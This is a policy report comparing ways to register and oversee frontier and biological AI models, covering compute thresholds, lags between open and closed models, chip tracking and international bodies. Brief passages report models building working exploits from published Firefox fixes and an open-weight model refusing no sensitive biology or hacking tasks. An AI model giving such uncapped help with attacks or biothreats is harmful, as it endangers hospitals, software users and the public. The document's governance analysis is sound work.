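Nobody appears to have published the training compute of all 13 Red tools, so there is no direct way to check how many a lower threshold would have covered. The revoked US threshold of 10^23 FLOP would have covered the largest versions of Evo 2, EDEN, ESM3 and xTrimo. But developers of the largest models tend to be more careful. Evo 2 and the open version of ESM3 both exclude some dangerous sequences from their training data, and Villalobos and Atanasov found that the most capable models tend to have more safeguards.

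Most models in Epoch AI's survey have between tens of millions and a few billion parameters. Training a protein model with 1 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens takes 6 × 10^20 FLOP, less than a hundredth of the revoked threshold of 10^23. A model of this size might predict mutations in one family of viruses well, because the task is narrow, so the threshold would probably have missed many of the Red tools.

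Lowering the threshold further would quickly bring in ordinary academic work. At Heim and Koessler's rental prices, 10^23 FLOP costs about $70,000 and 10^21 FLOP about $700. Epoch AI's cost estimates for biological models are roughly ten times higher, which would put 10^21 FLOP at about $7,000. A single university laboratory could still afford that, and universities produce the vast majority of published biological models. A threshold that low would also need a rule for adapted models, because fine-tuning can take very little compute.

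GovAI's *Managing Risks from AI-Enabled Biological Tools* expresses doubt that compute is a good guide to risk in this field. *We need more empirical research on biological AI model safety* adds that scaling up seems to bring only modest or inconsistent improvements. If so, even a well-chosen compute threshold would do poorly at separating high-risk biological models from low-risk ones.

### A list of named tools

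A list based on expert ratings would have included all 13 Red tools, because the ratings define which tools are Red. But rating tools in time is difficult, because experts can only rate a tool once it exists. Most of the 57 finalists had appeared in the 18 months before the research, and anyone could have copied the eight fully open tools before the ratings came out.

The index also probably missed some Red tools, because the team rated only 57 of the 367 it shortlisted. If the remaining 310 were Red at the same 23% rate, there would be about 71 more. The true number is probably lower, because the team deliberately chose more advanced tools to rate.

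RAND is developing a successor, the Risk Index Observatory, which is meant to update continuously. It will eventually use automated web searches to find new tools in near real time, and a language model to screen their technical descriptions before experts review them. The public will see summaries, and trusted governments will get the detailed assessments. This makes sense because a public ranking of the most dangerous tools could help someone misuse one.

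For its survey, Epoch AI started with about 34,000 papers, used language models to filter them and extract details, and had people examine 72 notable models by hand. It excluded 165 papers available only by individual purchase, and says it has limited insight into models that drug and biotechnology companies build for themselves. This kind of search suits academic biology, where researchers usually want to publish, but the paper often comes out at the same time as the model.

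Developers are also spread across many countries. The tools in the index came from 76 countries, and the 57 finalists alone came from 24. A list can include tools from any of them, but a government can impose duties only on developers within its jurisdiction.

### Controls on training data

Oversight based on data can begin earlier, because developers know what they plan to train on before they start. In August 2026, RAND published a plan of nine measures against AI-enabled biological attacks. According to Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026), the plan recommends protecting biological datasets as well as tools, and some of these resources have also contributed to current medical advances.

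Evo 2 shows that withholding training data can remove a dangerous ability from a model, at least until someone trains it further. It is less clear whether this would work as a general policy. *We need more empirical research on biological AI model safety* points out that all organisms are related, so a model might learn something useful about dangerous viruses from distant species. If that happens often, restricting viral data would achieve little. In Epoch AI's survey, 46% of the models had openly shared training data, and it may be impossible to withdraw copies of it.

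A government could leave the data open and require notice from anyone who trains a model on it. Of the 1,009 models whose training data Epoch AI could identify, 38 used GISAID, a database of influenza and coronavirus sequences. A small office could review that many. Developers would have to give notice regardless of whether they used 10^19 or 10^24 FLOP, so the rule could cover narrow tools that predict how a virus might escape immunity. That is one of the functions that put tools in the Red group.

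Such a rule would have missed any Red tool whose abilities came from ordinary protein data. It would also depend on honest reporting by developers, since outsiders can't easily see what data a private model was trained on. But it could have alerted an authority to a small pathogen model before its release, which neither a 10^23 threshold nor a list of finished tools would have done.

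## How much warning a registry gives before smaller models catch up

The best argument for a high threshold is that a registry can give warning of small models without listing them. If the largest models usually acquire a dangerous capability first, an authority that tracks only those will know what smaller models may be able to do some months later, and most developers won't have to register.

### The early-warning argument

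Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, set out the reasoning behind this. They treat a model's performance p as depending on the money i that its developer spends on computation:

p = f_a(f_h(i))

Here f_h converts money into operations, and f_a converts operations into performance. Chips get cheaper and training methods improve, so both functions rise over time. This produces an "access effect", in which a given level of performance costs less each year, so more developers can reach it. It also produces a "performance effect", in which the same budget buys a better model each year, so the biggest spenders move ahead while everyone else reaches the biggest spenders' earlier level.

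In the paper's example, a large investor, a mid-sized company and an individual each have a fixed budget. As efficiency improves, the investor is the first to train a model with a dangerous capability, followed by the company and then the individual. Pilz and colleagues call the interval before the capability spreads to malicious or irresponsible users a critical period. Governments could use this period to collect test results from the large developers and prepare defences, perhaps with the help of those developers' stronger models.

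On this argument, a high threshold is safe only if the largest models gain the capability first, their developers test for it, the results reach an authority, and someone has enough time to act before smaller models catch up.

### The lead of the largest models

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested models' hacking abilities since 2023. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, it reports that the most capable models have consistently been closed, meaning their developers keep the parameters private. This fits the argument, since most of the biggest spenders keep their best models closed.

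Within the leading group, capability follows training compute less closely. Epoch AI estimates that xAI's Grok 4 took 5 × 10^26 FLOP to train and OpenAI's GPT-5 only 6.6 × 10^25, about an eighth as much. The two came out a month apart in the summer of 2025. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score, GPT-5 got 150.0 and Grok 4 got 147.4. Both compute figures are speculative, and the margins of error on the scores overlap. But if the estimates are roughly right, the EU's lower threshold would have covered both models, while a threshold of 10^26 FLOP would have covered Grok 4 and missed GPT-5, which was at least as good.

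A smaller developer can also take the lead in a single skill. In August 2026 the Chinese company Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, which scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of finding known security weaknesses. It beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). On ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn weaknesses into working attacks, GLM-5.3 was behind both. According to noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026), Z.ai said that it had reused GLM-5.2's base model and that every gain came from post-training. The largest models therefore still led in the more dangerous skill, but they no longer had a lead in finding known weaknesses that could serve as a warning.

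### Testing and reporting

Pilz and colleagues acknowledge that developers may miss a dangerous capability if they don't test rigorously, and that it may come to light only after release. Even a careful test before release can understate what people will do with the same model a few months later, because it uses only the techniques known at the time. Mozilla used Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to look for security bugs in its Firefox browser. In *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026), it attributes its success partly to more capable models and partly to much better techniques for steering and combining them.

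European officials are still acquiring the means to check developers' results. In November 2026, the AI Office chose a consortium led by the consulting firm Capgemini to build tools for evaluating hacking abilities and run assessments on demand, according to ITPro's *Capgemini to lead EU consortium for AI safety and cyber risk assessment*. ITPro also reported that the EU's code of practice didn't specify how developers should test their systems. The British and American institutes can already do this work. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) finished its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) 22 days after the model's release.

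Companies may also keep their results to themselves. On November 9, 2026, seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, pledged to share information about known risks, and non-sensitive test results would go into a public directory. But the French presidency's announcement included no timetable or penalties, as Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) reports.

A company's silence about a model takes away the most warning time when the company uses the model internally before releasing it. Edwards and Emberson (2026) note in *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* that unreleased closed models make the true gap between closed and open models larger than the one they measure. Suppose a company finishes a model in January, releases it in June, and an open-weight model matches it in October. An authority that got the test results in January would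 have nine months to prepare for the open-weight model, instead of the four it would have if it had to wait for the release.

### Forecasts under the EU code

Companies that sign the EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) must provide one kind of warning that can arrive before there is any model to test. They define tiers of systemic risk by what a model can do, and must then estimate when they will have a model that goes beyond the highest tier they have already reached. The estimate can be a range of dates or a probability distribution. Companies must justify it and include it in the safety framework they give the AI Office.

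An official could add the typical lag of open-weight models to such a forecast. Suppose a company writes in January 2027 that it expects to reach a tier for automated hacking that September. If the lag is four to seven months, an open-weight model with similar abilities would appear between January and April 2028. The official would have at least a year's notice, much more than a test result could give.

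The forecast covers only the company's own models, however, and each company defines its own tiers, so two forecasts may not describe the same danger. Companies that haven't signed don't have to make a forecast. A signatory also has some reason to forecast a late date for the next tier, because reaching it brings demands for stronger safeguards. Nobody appears to have published a comparison of these forecasts with what happened, so it is hard to know how reliable they are.

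### Measured lags

To measure a lag, researchers usually take an open-weight model, find the first closed model that scored as high, and count the time between them. HeadTopics' *中国企業主導のオープンソースAI、プロプライエタリ型と性能差は？* reports that Sebastian Raschka, a language-model engineer, did this in December 2026 for models released since May 2024. Raschka used one frozen version of a general index from the testing company Artificial Analysis, because the tests in its regular index keep changing.

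When Moonshot released the parameters of Kimi K3.1 Pro, the model matched Claude Fable 5.1, which had come out 64 days earlier. This lag grows by a day every day until a better open-weight model appears, so by December 3 it had reached 93 days. Lags are therefore shortest on release day. Measured then, Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind, Kimi K3 was 95, DeepSeek-R1 was 130 and Amazon's Ergo was 175.

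Edwards and Emberson avoid this problem by averaging over time. They put the lag at four months since January 2026, up from three in Epoch AI's analysis the previous October. Mozilla got 4.4 months by comparing the length of tasks that models can complete, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. Mozilla also found that this length doubles every 3.9 months for open models and every 5.5 months for closed ones. If both rates continued, open models would catch up in about 11 months. That projection seems too simple, since Epoch AI's figures suggest the gap has widened slightly.

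AISI tested hacking with 70 short tasks and a set of simulated computer networks. One network takes 32 steps to break into, about 20 hours' work for a human expert. Z.ai's GLM-5.2 was four months behind the closed models on the short tasks and almost seven months behind on that network. In 2025, AISI had measured lags of six to ten months. The networks had no active defenders, so the results are only a rough guide to attacks on well-protected organisations. CAISI's assessment also found that GLM-5.2's hacking abilities matched those of a model released about four months earlier.

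Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives a lag of six to seven months for GLM-5.3 in October 2026. The underlying index combines about fifteen tests, most of them about building working attacks. The longer lag may partly reflect a jump by closed models in April 2026, when Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 showed some of the largest gains AISI had seen. AISI had warned that its own figure did not predict whether open models would repeat that jump.

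The measured lag depends at least as much on the choice of tests as on the date. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 tests and finds a lag of four to six months on public tests and eight to ten months on private ones. Developers can train for a public test, deliberately or not, so the shorter lags may overstate how close open models are.

| Source | Comparison | Lag |
|---|---|---|
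| HeadTopics, on Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro on a frozen general index | 64 days at release, 93 on December 3, 2026 |
| Edwards and Emberson | Best open and closed models, average since January 2026 | 4 months |
| Tom's Hardware, on Mozilla | Length of tasks completed | 4.4 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2, all abilities tested | About 6 months |
| AISI | GLM-5.2, hacking | 4–7 months |
| Epoch AI | GLM-5.3, hacking | 6–7 months |
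| *How far behind are open models?* | Public tests | 4–6 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Private tests | 8–10 months |

These lags end when someone can download the model, but an attacker may not have the hardware to run it. Kimi K3's parameters take up about 1.56 terabytes, and Mozilla's recommended setup uses at least 64 specialised chips. A criminal group could rent them, but someone with a gaming computer would have to wait for a smaller model. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that models small enough for consumer graphics chips were a year or less behind the best models. So the authorities may have about a year before a capability reaches people with ordinary hardware, but only a few months before it reaches a well-funded group.

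### Open weights and low compute

Having open weights doesn't determine whether a model falls below a threshold. Llama 3.1 405B is open and far above the EU's threshold, and Kimi K3 is probably above it too. OpenAI's o4-mini is closed and probably below it. The published lags therefore apply fairly directly to the American states' threshold of 10^26, which few if any open-weight models have passed. For the EU's threshold, the relevant models are those trained with less than 10^25.

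The table shows a rough calculation that applies Raschka's method to Epoch AI's data on four open-weight models, using their scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The compute figure for GLM-5 excludes post-training. It comes from the standard formula, using the 40 billion active parameters and 28.5 trillion training tokens that *GLM-5 Scales Up* reports.

| Open-weight model | Training compute (FLOP) | Release | First closed model to score as high | Lag |
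|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B Thinking | 4.8 × 10^24 | July 25, 2025 | o3, April 16, 2025 | 100 days |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 4.2 × 10^24 | December 1, 2025 | o3, April 16, 2025 | 229 days |
| Kimi K2.5 | 5.8 × 10^24 | January 27, 2026 | GPT-5, August 7, 2025 | 173 days |
| GLM-5 | 6.8 × 10^24 | February 11, 2026 | o3, April 16, 2025 | 301 days |

The lags range from a little over three months to about ten, somewhat longer than those for the best open-weight models of any size. They are also sensitive to small changes in score. If Kimi K2.5 had scored one point lower, it would have matched o3 instead of GPT-5, and its lag would have been 286 days. The margins of error on these scores are several points wide.

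Kimi K2.5 caught up with GPT-5 much faster than trends in algorithmic efficiency would suggest. Epoch AI's speculative estimate is that GPT-5 used about 11 times as much compute. If the compute needed for a given capability falls by two-thirds each year, closing that gap should take 2.2 years, but Kimi K2.5 did it in under six months. Distillation and well-chosen post-training could explain the difference. An authority that relied on efficiency trends to predict its warning time would have greatly overestimated it.

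For closed models, the lag can disappear. OpenAI released o3 and o4-mini on the same day in April 2025, and they scored 147.3 and 146.9. A developer that trains a large model can produce a small one of similar ability straight away. A closed release like this matters less for safety than an open one would, because OpenAI can still monitor its users and withdraw the model.

### A timeline from notification to open-weight equivalent

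The earlier hospital example shows how these intervals combine. The developer notifies the authority of its model on January 15, 2027, finds on February 20 that the model can break into hospital software, and releases it on March 10. In this version, the developer keeps the weights private, so it can block attackers. The hospitals' main worry is then the first open-weight model with the same ability.

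The table gives the number of days between when the authority learns of the capability and when that model arrives. The columns use Raschka's 64 days, Epoch AI's overall average of four months, and seven months, the upper end for hacking. The last column assumes the capability takes a full year to reach consumer hardware.

| When the authority learns of the capability | May 13, 2027 (64 days) | July 10, 2027 (4 months) | October 10, 2027 (7 months) | March 10, 2028 (consumer hardware) |
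|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 20, straight after the test | 82 | 140 | 232 | 384 |
| March 10, at release | 64 | 122 | 214 | 366 |
| April 28, after investigating an attack | 15 | 73 | 165 | 317 |

The January notification adds at most 18 days to the warning, and only if the authority uses it to ask for the February results. After March 10, outside testers can examine the model whether or not anyone has registered it. Most of the warning comes from the time smaller models take to catch up, and a registry adds much more than 18 days only if a developer delays releasing a model for a long time.

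### How long repairs take

Mozilla's work on Firefox gives some idea of how long defenders need. Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in April 2026 after gaining access to Mythos Preview, compared with about 420 in the previous 14 months, according to CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes*. At the earlier rate, the April fixes would have taken about 14 months, which is longer than any interval in the timeline.

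This supports Pilz and colleagues' suggestion that the leaders' models could help with defence. It also means a warning is far more useful to an organisation with access to the strongest model than to one that has only been told about the danger.

A fix protects users only once they install it. Mozilla usually keeps detailed bug reports private for several months after shipping a fix, to protect people who are slow to update. If "several" means three, a month of repairs and three months of updates take about 120 days. With a four-month lag, there is enough time if the authority learns of the capability in February, barely enough if it learns at release, and too little if it learns in late April. With a 64-day lag, there is too little time in every case. Firefox is a favourable example, because its developer had early access and a large security team. A hospital with old equipment and a small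 technical staff would probably need longer.

Governments' response time also uses up some of the interval. *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) reports that AISI recorded the jump in hacking abilities in April 2026 and that the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes countries (the US, UK, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) issued a call to action in late June. That gap of about two months is a large part of a four-to-seven-month lag, although defenders such as Mozilla had already started work.

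A published fix shows attackers where the weakness was, so they can target people who haven't installed it. In Anthropic's *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits*, Mythos Preview built working attacks from eight of 18 recent Firefox fixes without human help, and Anthropic's public models also built some when the company turned off their safeguards. Epoch AI then found that GLM-5.3 could do this for six Firefox releases, using fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet shipped to users, at roughly $1,000 per attack.

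The early-warning argument has a serious problem, because an open-weight model that is months behind at finding new weaknesses can still exploit those that a stronger model has found and defenders have begun to fix. For these attacks, the time available depends on how quickly users install updates, not on how long the open-weight model takes to match the leader.

### Dangers that arrive without a larger model first

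Pilz and colleagues expect most dangerous capabilities to appear first in large general-purpose models, but they acknowledge exceptions, the clearest of which is specialist models. They cite the protein model AlphaFold as a narrow tool that is capable with little compute. Training it took about 10^20 FLOP, a hundred-thousandth of the EU's threshold. If a small biology model is the first to predict how a virus could escape immunity, the authority has no larger model to learn from.

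Even a long warning is of limited use where attack is much easier than defence. Software makers can repair a bug once they know about it, but Pilz and colleagues doubt that a very capable protein model could easily find a cure for a toxic agent designed with a somewhat weaker one. General open-weight models are also catching up in biology. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*, the nonprofit SaferAI found GLM-5.2 only a few months behind leading closed models on biology and hacking tasks. GLM-5.2 refused none of the sensitive tasks in either field.

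The lag exists only while leading developers keep their models' parameters private. If a developer publishes them, or a thief copies and circulates them, attackers can use the original model without waiting for a smaller one to catch up.

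## Alternatives to a single compute threshold, compared by what they would cover

The largest models give early warning about smaller ones only if developers look for dangerous capabilities and report them, and a compute figure doesn't show whether they do either. Researchers have proposed registers with other triggers, such as a company's spending, a model's test results, its number of users, or chip ownership.

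Five hypothetical systems help to compare these designs. The first four appeared in the earlier comparison of current laws.

- A company with $4 billion in annual revenue trains a flagship model with 2 × 10^26 FLOP.
- A start-up with $50 million in revenue trains an identical model.
- A developer releases an open-weight language model trained with 8 × 10^24 FLOP.
- A laboratory trains a biology model with 5 × 10^23 FLOP.
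- A large AI company trains a model with 9 × 10^25 FLOP, uses it only for its own research and has no plans to release it.

### Registering companies by their spending

In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue that the law should apply to large AI developers rather than to particular models. Their sample wording covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research and development in the previous calendar year or plans to in the current one. They estimate that five to ten American firms are at the frontier.

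The best argument for tracking companies instead of models is that some risks don't come from any single model. A company might let a foreign government steal a powerful training method, or fail to vet an employee who then sabotages its safety systems. It might also own a very capable agent that lacks dangerous biological knowledge and a much weaker model that has it. The two together could be more dangerous than either alone, yet a register of models might list only the more capable one.

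A company register also avoids the question of what counts as a new model, which came up with GPT-5.6 Luna and Sol. Under one version of Ball and Ramakrishnan's scheme, a company would report regularly on major new capabilities and dangerous tendencies in anything it was training, storing or using. The internal model would therefore appear in the next report, even though it is below New York's threshold and its developer probably doesn't have to notify the EU about it.

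The start-up would probably fall below Ball and Ramakrishnan's $1 billion trigger. Renting chips for its final training run costs about $140 million at Heim and Koessler's prices. If that run takes 40% of the company's computation, the share Kumar and Manning assume for released models, the company spends $350 million on chips in total. It would have to spend another $650 million on staff and everything else to reach $1 billion. Ball and Ramakrishnan offer that figure only as an illustration. A trigger of $300 million would cover the start-up before it started training, because planned spending counts.

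Lowering the spending threshold can't solve the whole problem. Bommasani and colleagues caution against company-level thresholds because small firms can build influential and risky models, and they give DeepSeek as an example. At the same rental prices, the computation behind DeepSeek-R1 would cost only about $2.8 million. DeepSeek's full research budget must have been much larger, but a threshold low enough to include every company that could afford such a run would cover a great many firms. Bommasani and colleagues also worry that company-level thresholds would cover large companies in other industries that are only experimenting with AI. A test based on AI spending mostly avoids this because it ignores the rest of the business.

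Companies could try to stay below the limit by dividing their spending among subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that banking and labour law already have ways to treat related companies as one, and that evasion would be obvious in such a small industry. If dangerous capabilities spread widely, they think the leading companies would still need special rules, but they admit that they have no very good answer for developers behind the frontier.

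### Adding capability tests

Bommasani and colleagues compare possible triggers by when and how easily they can be measured, and whether outsiders can check the result. Compute is available earliest, then test results, and user numbers only after release. Outsiders can check test results more easily than compute, because another laboratory can repeat the tests, whereas checking a compute total may require monitoring the developer's chips. Bommasani and colleagues would use compute, if at all, as an easy first filter. They consider test results and observed impact promising triggers, but not yet practical.

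How a law combines its triggers matters as much as which triggers it uses. Suppose 40 models exceed a compute threshold and 400 smaller ones don't, and good tests would reveal a dangerous capability in 12 of the large models and five of the small ones. If officials test only the models above the threshold, they test 40 and find 12 dangerous ones. If a bad test result is enough to require registration regardless of compute, they can find all 17, but they must test all 440 models.

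Another objection, from Ball and Ramakrishnan, is that a law that applies only to models with known dangerous properties gives developers a reason not to look for those properties. Outside testers can partly make up for this once a model is public, and officials with a legal right of access could do so earlier. Neither helps with a model that officials have never heard of. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that a cautiously written capability trigger might be reasonable for models that clearly show highly dangerous abilities.

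Tests can also find only the dangers that testers have thought of. For that reason, *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes keeping compute as the trigger and using broad capability tests to update the threshold. When a model reached a given level of performance with less compute than any earlier model, regulators would lower the threshold, with a safety margin because the tests are imprecise.

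DeepSeek-R1 shows how this might have worked. On Epoch AI's estimates, it came close to OpenAI's o1 with a tenth of the compute. If regulators had counted that as matching o1, they would have cut a threshold of 10^25 FLOP to 10^24, which is low enough to cover R1. But they could have made the change only after R1's release, and because of one unusually efficient model, the lower threshold would also have covered every ordinary model between 10^24 and 10^25 FLOP.

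### Counting users

An open-weight model can spread without its developer knowing who uses it. *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk* (Röttger, Hovy and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, therefore proposes collecting user numbers from whoever offers the model to the public or to employees. That could be the developer, a cloud company or a small firm with a popular app.

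Each month, these providers would report how many people had sent a model more than a set number of requests. They would count registered accounts, or IP addresses if they couldn't count accounts. The authority would add up these counts for each model. Providers with few users would be exempt from reporting.

If three companies host the same open-weight model and report 900,000, 700,000 and 600,000 European users in one month, their total of 2.2 million exceeds a threshold of 2 million, although none reaches it alone. Röttger and colleagues don't set a threshold but expect it to be in the millions.

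A company that buys access to a model and builds an app for 500,000 people looks like a single user to the host, so the proposal would have the app's owner report user numbers as well. This leads to some double counting, which Röttger and colleagues consider negligible. They reject two easier sources of data, download figures because they don't show how many people use a model, and surveys because most people don't know which version they are using.

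The main objection is that popularity is a poor guide to catastrophic harm, and Röttger and colleagues largely agree. They designed the measure for harms that grow with use, such as political bias and misinformation, and think wide use alone could not plausibly cause a catastrophe. The measure would not count someone who runs the open-weight model on private hardware to attack a hospital.

The reports could still help indirectly by alerting the Commission to widely used open models that it could then designate. The information would arrive at least several weeks after release, and Röttger and colleagues leave open whether the AI Act allows the Commission to demand it.

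### The 12-month rule

*Frontier AI Auditing* would treat any general-purpose system within a year of the best as frontier, so a developer couldn't avoid coverage by training efficiently. The four open-weight models compared earlier were all trained with less than 10^25 FLOP, but all would be covered because they trailed the best closed models by 100 to 301 days at release.

Models like GLM-5 would not stay in the class for long. GLM-5 matched o3 301 days after o3's release, so by the same count it would leave the class 64 days after its own release, even though anyone could still download it. A relative compute threshold has a similar weakness, but a model can drop out of this class within weeks.

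The number of models covered would also depend on the pace of progress. If the best score on a general index rises from 150 to 160 in a year, every model that scores at least 150 is within a year of the leader. If the best score rises only from 159 to 160, a model needs at least 159 to count. A slowdown would therefore leave very few systems in the class, as *Frontier AI Auditing* acknowledges, even if those just outside it were as dangerous as before.

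General tests can also miss dangerous specialist tools, such as a biology model that scores badly on them. The proposal would therefore add separate thresholds for particular kinds of risk. It also suggests that expert officials could quickly exempt harmless systems, which would make a broad rule less burdensome.

The rule is part of a plan for independent audits of whole companies, including the models they use internally. Auditors would get confidential access to staff, training processes, and records of how a company allocates its computing power. This is far more intrusive than a compute notification and would reveal much more about the internal model. The audits would also require specialist staff, and *Frontier AI Auditing* estimates that organisations specialising in this kind of safety evaluation employ only a few hundred people full-time.

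The audit plan focuses on closed-weight models because much of it covers access to things that open-weight developers have already published. A registry could use the 12-month definition to cover open-weight models too, but it would then need another way to examine them.

### Tracking chips, data centres and cloud customers

A developer needs chips before it can train a model, so tracking chips can give the earliest notice. Al Ramiah and colleagues propose a global registry of computing hardware, records that follow chips through the supply chain, and identity checks on customers who buy computing power. *The Closing Window* recommends that the next generation of chips include built-in hardware that must securely confirm a chip's location before the chip will work.

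With these records, officials would know who owns how many chips, where they are and who rents them. They could estimate the largest training run each owner could complete. If every cloud company reported to the same authority, that authority could also add up the parts of a run that a customer had split among several companies.

Officials still wouldn't know what a training run was for or what the finished model could do. They would need monitoring inside the data centre even to tell training from everyday use, and according to *The Closing Window*, that monitoring technology so far exists only as prototypes and demonstrations.

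Chip tracking works best when large training runs need large, conspicuous sites. The flagship matches the earlier example of a 58-day run on 100,000 Nvidia H100s. The other systems, apart from the start-up's model, would need far fewer chips to train in the same time at the same utilisation.

| System | H100s needed to finish in 58 days |
|---|---|
| Flagship or start-up's model | 100,000 |
| Internal model | 45,000 |
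| Open-weight model | 4,000 |
| Biology model | 250 |

Al Ramiah and colleagues mention a possible threshold of 10^20 operations per second for a computing cluster. That is the peak speed of about 101,000 H100s, so it would narrowly exclude even the flagship's cluster. A threshold low enough to include 4,000 chips would cover the open-weight model's developer, along with many sites unrelated to frontier AI. A threshold of 250 chips would cover ordinary research clusters.

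AI computing power is easier to track because it is currently concentrated. Relatively few large data centres hold the vast majority of it, and a small number of factories make virtually all advanced chips. *The Closing Window* suggests preserving this concentration by encouraging small customers to rent chips through the cloud instead of buying them.

Chips already sold are much harder to find, especially if smugglers or armed forces have them. A high share of tracked chips can also be misleading, because if officials could account for 98% of 10 million chips, the remaining 200,000 would be enough for two clusters the size of the flagship's. Better algorithms make each untracked chip more useful, and advances in training a model across several sites could weaken tracking further.

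Tracking is also of little use after a model's release, because a few chips can run a frontier model that may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train.

Both proposals go beyond registration and are meant to let governments halt dangerous training. A registry would need only the ownership, location and customer records, which are less intrusive than limits built into the hardware. Even so, rival states would have to trust each other's figures. *The Closing Window* points out that the United States and the Soviet Union accepted inspections of nuclear sites under the START treaties despite deep mutual distrust.

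### An international monitoring body

National registries also leave gaps between countries. For example, British officials had tested Claude Mythos Preview while the European Commission still had no access to it. An international body could pass on such test results and ask every government for the same information.

On September 21, 2026, Finland and Norway launched an appeal urging UN members to explore an institution that would set standards, enable verification and bring states together when AI systems cross capability thresholds. The appeal, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), also calls for mandatory testing before release and shared reporting of serious incidents. It lists 22 signatories, from 20 countries and the European Commission. Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, compared the institution to the International Atomic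 Energy Agency, according to *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (News, 2026).

The comparison with nuclear inspection is only partly apt, because inspectors can account for physical material and a capability isn't physical. The new body would have to rely on test results or count something physical, such as chips. The appeal isn't binding and doesn't define the thresholds, according to Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026), so we can't tell which of the five systems the body would cover.

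Neither the United States nor China signed at the launch, although they have most of the leading developers. Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, argued that safeguards would be in both countries' interest, according to DCNews' *22 de state susțin apelul pentru menținerea inteligenței artificiale „sub control uman”*. He preferred a body like the IAEA within the UN but wanted to keep other options open so that nobody would reject the idea because of the UN's role. In May, OpenAI had also backed a global body led by the United States with China as a member, according to The Express Tribune's *OpenAI floats idea of global AI watchdog* (2026).

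Another objection, from Matthias Spielkamp of the campaign group AlgorithmWatch, is that a global agreement would take years to negotiate while companies carried on as before. According to cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI*, he wants governments to enforce existing European law and computer-crime laws now, with the threat of prison for executives or fines in the billions. Governments could do this while negotiating an agreement, and enforcement would produce some of the information that an international body would later need to share.

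A narrower proposal might be quicker to put in place. On October 13, about 400 scientists, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, called for an international body to set containment standards for AI systems with advanced hacking abilities and keep a registry of significant security incidents. According to CNA's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI*, the scientists want the registry to become public eventually. The registry would record harm only after it happened, but it could have given the European Commission the overview of the summer's incidents that it still lacked in November.

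The AI researcher Yann LeCun did not sign and has argued that those incidents mainly reflect engineering failures, not existential risks from AI. Even if he is right, a shared record of engineering failures would help other laboratories avoid them.

### Resilience as an alternative

*The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) calls societal resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks. Resilience means preparing society to withstand attacks and accidents, whichever model is involved. A hospital that has fixed security flaws in its software is safer from attacks that use a registered model and from those that use an open-weight model unknown to the authorities. This makes resilience especially valuable against systems that a register is likely to miss.

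Ball and Ramakrishnan reach a similar conclusion from their own proposal's main weakness, which is that dangerous capabilities could spread to many small developers. If that happens, they think massive investment in protecting critical infrastructure would be amply justified. The alternative, strict limits on who may own or use powerful models, would threaten personal liberty and might not work without close international cooperation. They expect defenders to need frontier models too, as Mozilla did when it used Mythos Preview to repair Firefox.

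But resilience takes time to build. Kapoor and colleagues expect the pace of AI's effects to depend more on human and organisational change than on AI's capabilities. If so, hospitals and software companies may also be slow to improve their defences. Resilience also helps less where attack is much easier than defence.

A registry can help defenders decide what to prepare for first. The hospitals in the earlier example could use their limited repair time far better if they knew that a model could attack a particular kind of patient-record system. That information would have to come from tests.

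### The designs against the five systems

The table shows which systems each design would cover and when. It uses the EU's compute threshold as a baseline and leaves out resilience and the international body because neither currently has a rule for identifying particular systems. The company row uses the $1 billion trigger.

| Design | Flagship | Start-up's model | Open-weight model | Biology model | Internal model | Filings and intrusion |
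|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU compute threshold | Yes, around the start of training | Yes, around the start of training | No | No | No, without plans for the EU market | One short notice per model |
| Company spending | Yes, company known before training | Probably not | Only if the developer spends enough | Probably not | Yes, in the next regular report | Regular reports from a few firms; some confidential details |
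| Capability tests for all models | Yes, after training | Yes, after training | Yes, at release or later | Only with specialist tests | Only if the developer reports it or gives access | Many tests; access to unreleased models |
| Number of users | Yes, weeks after release | Only if popular | Only if popular with hosted users | Probably not | No, too few users | Monthly counts from large providers; little intrusion |
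| 12-month rule with company audits | Yes, after training | Yes, after training | Meets the definition, but outside the audit plan | No, without a separate threshold | Yes, during an audit | Few filings; deep access to company records and staff |
| Chip and cloud tracking | Chips known before training | Chips known before training | Only with a low cluster threshold | Rarely | Chips known before training, but not their purpose | Records from chipmakers, data centres and clouds; possible inspections |

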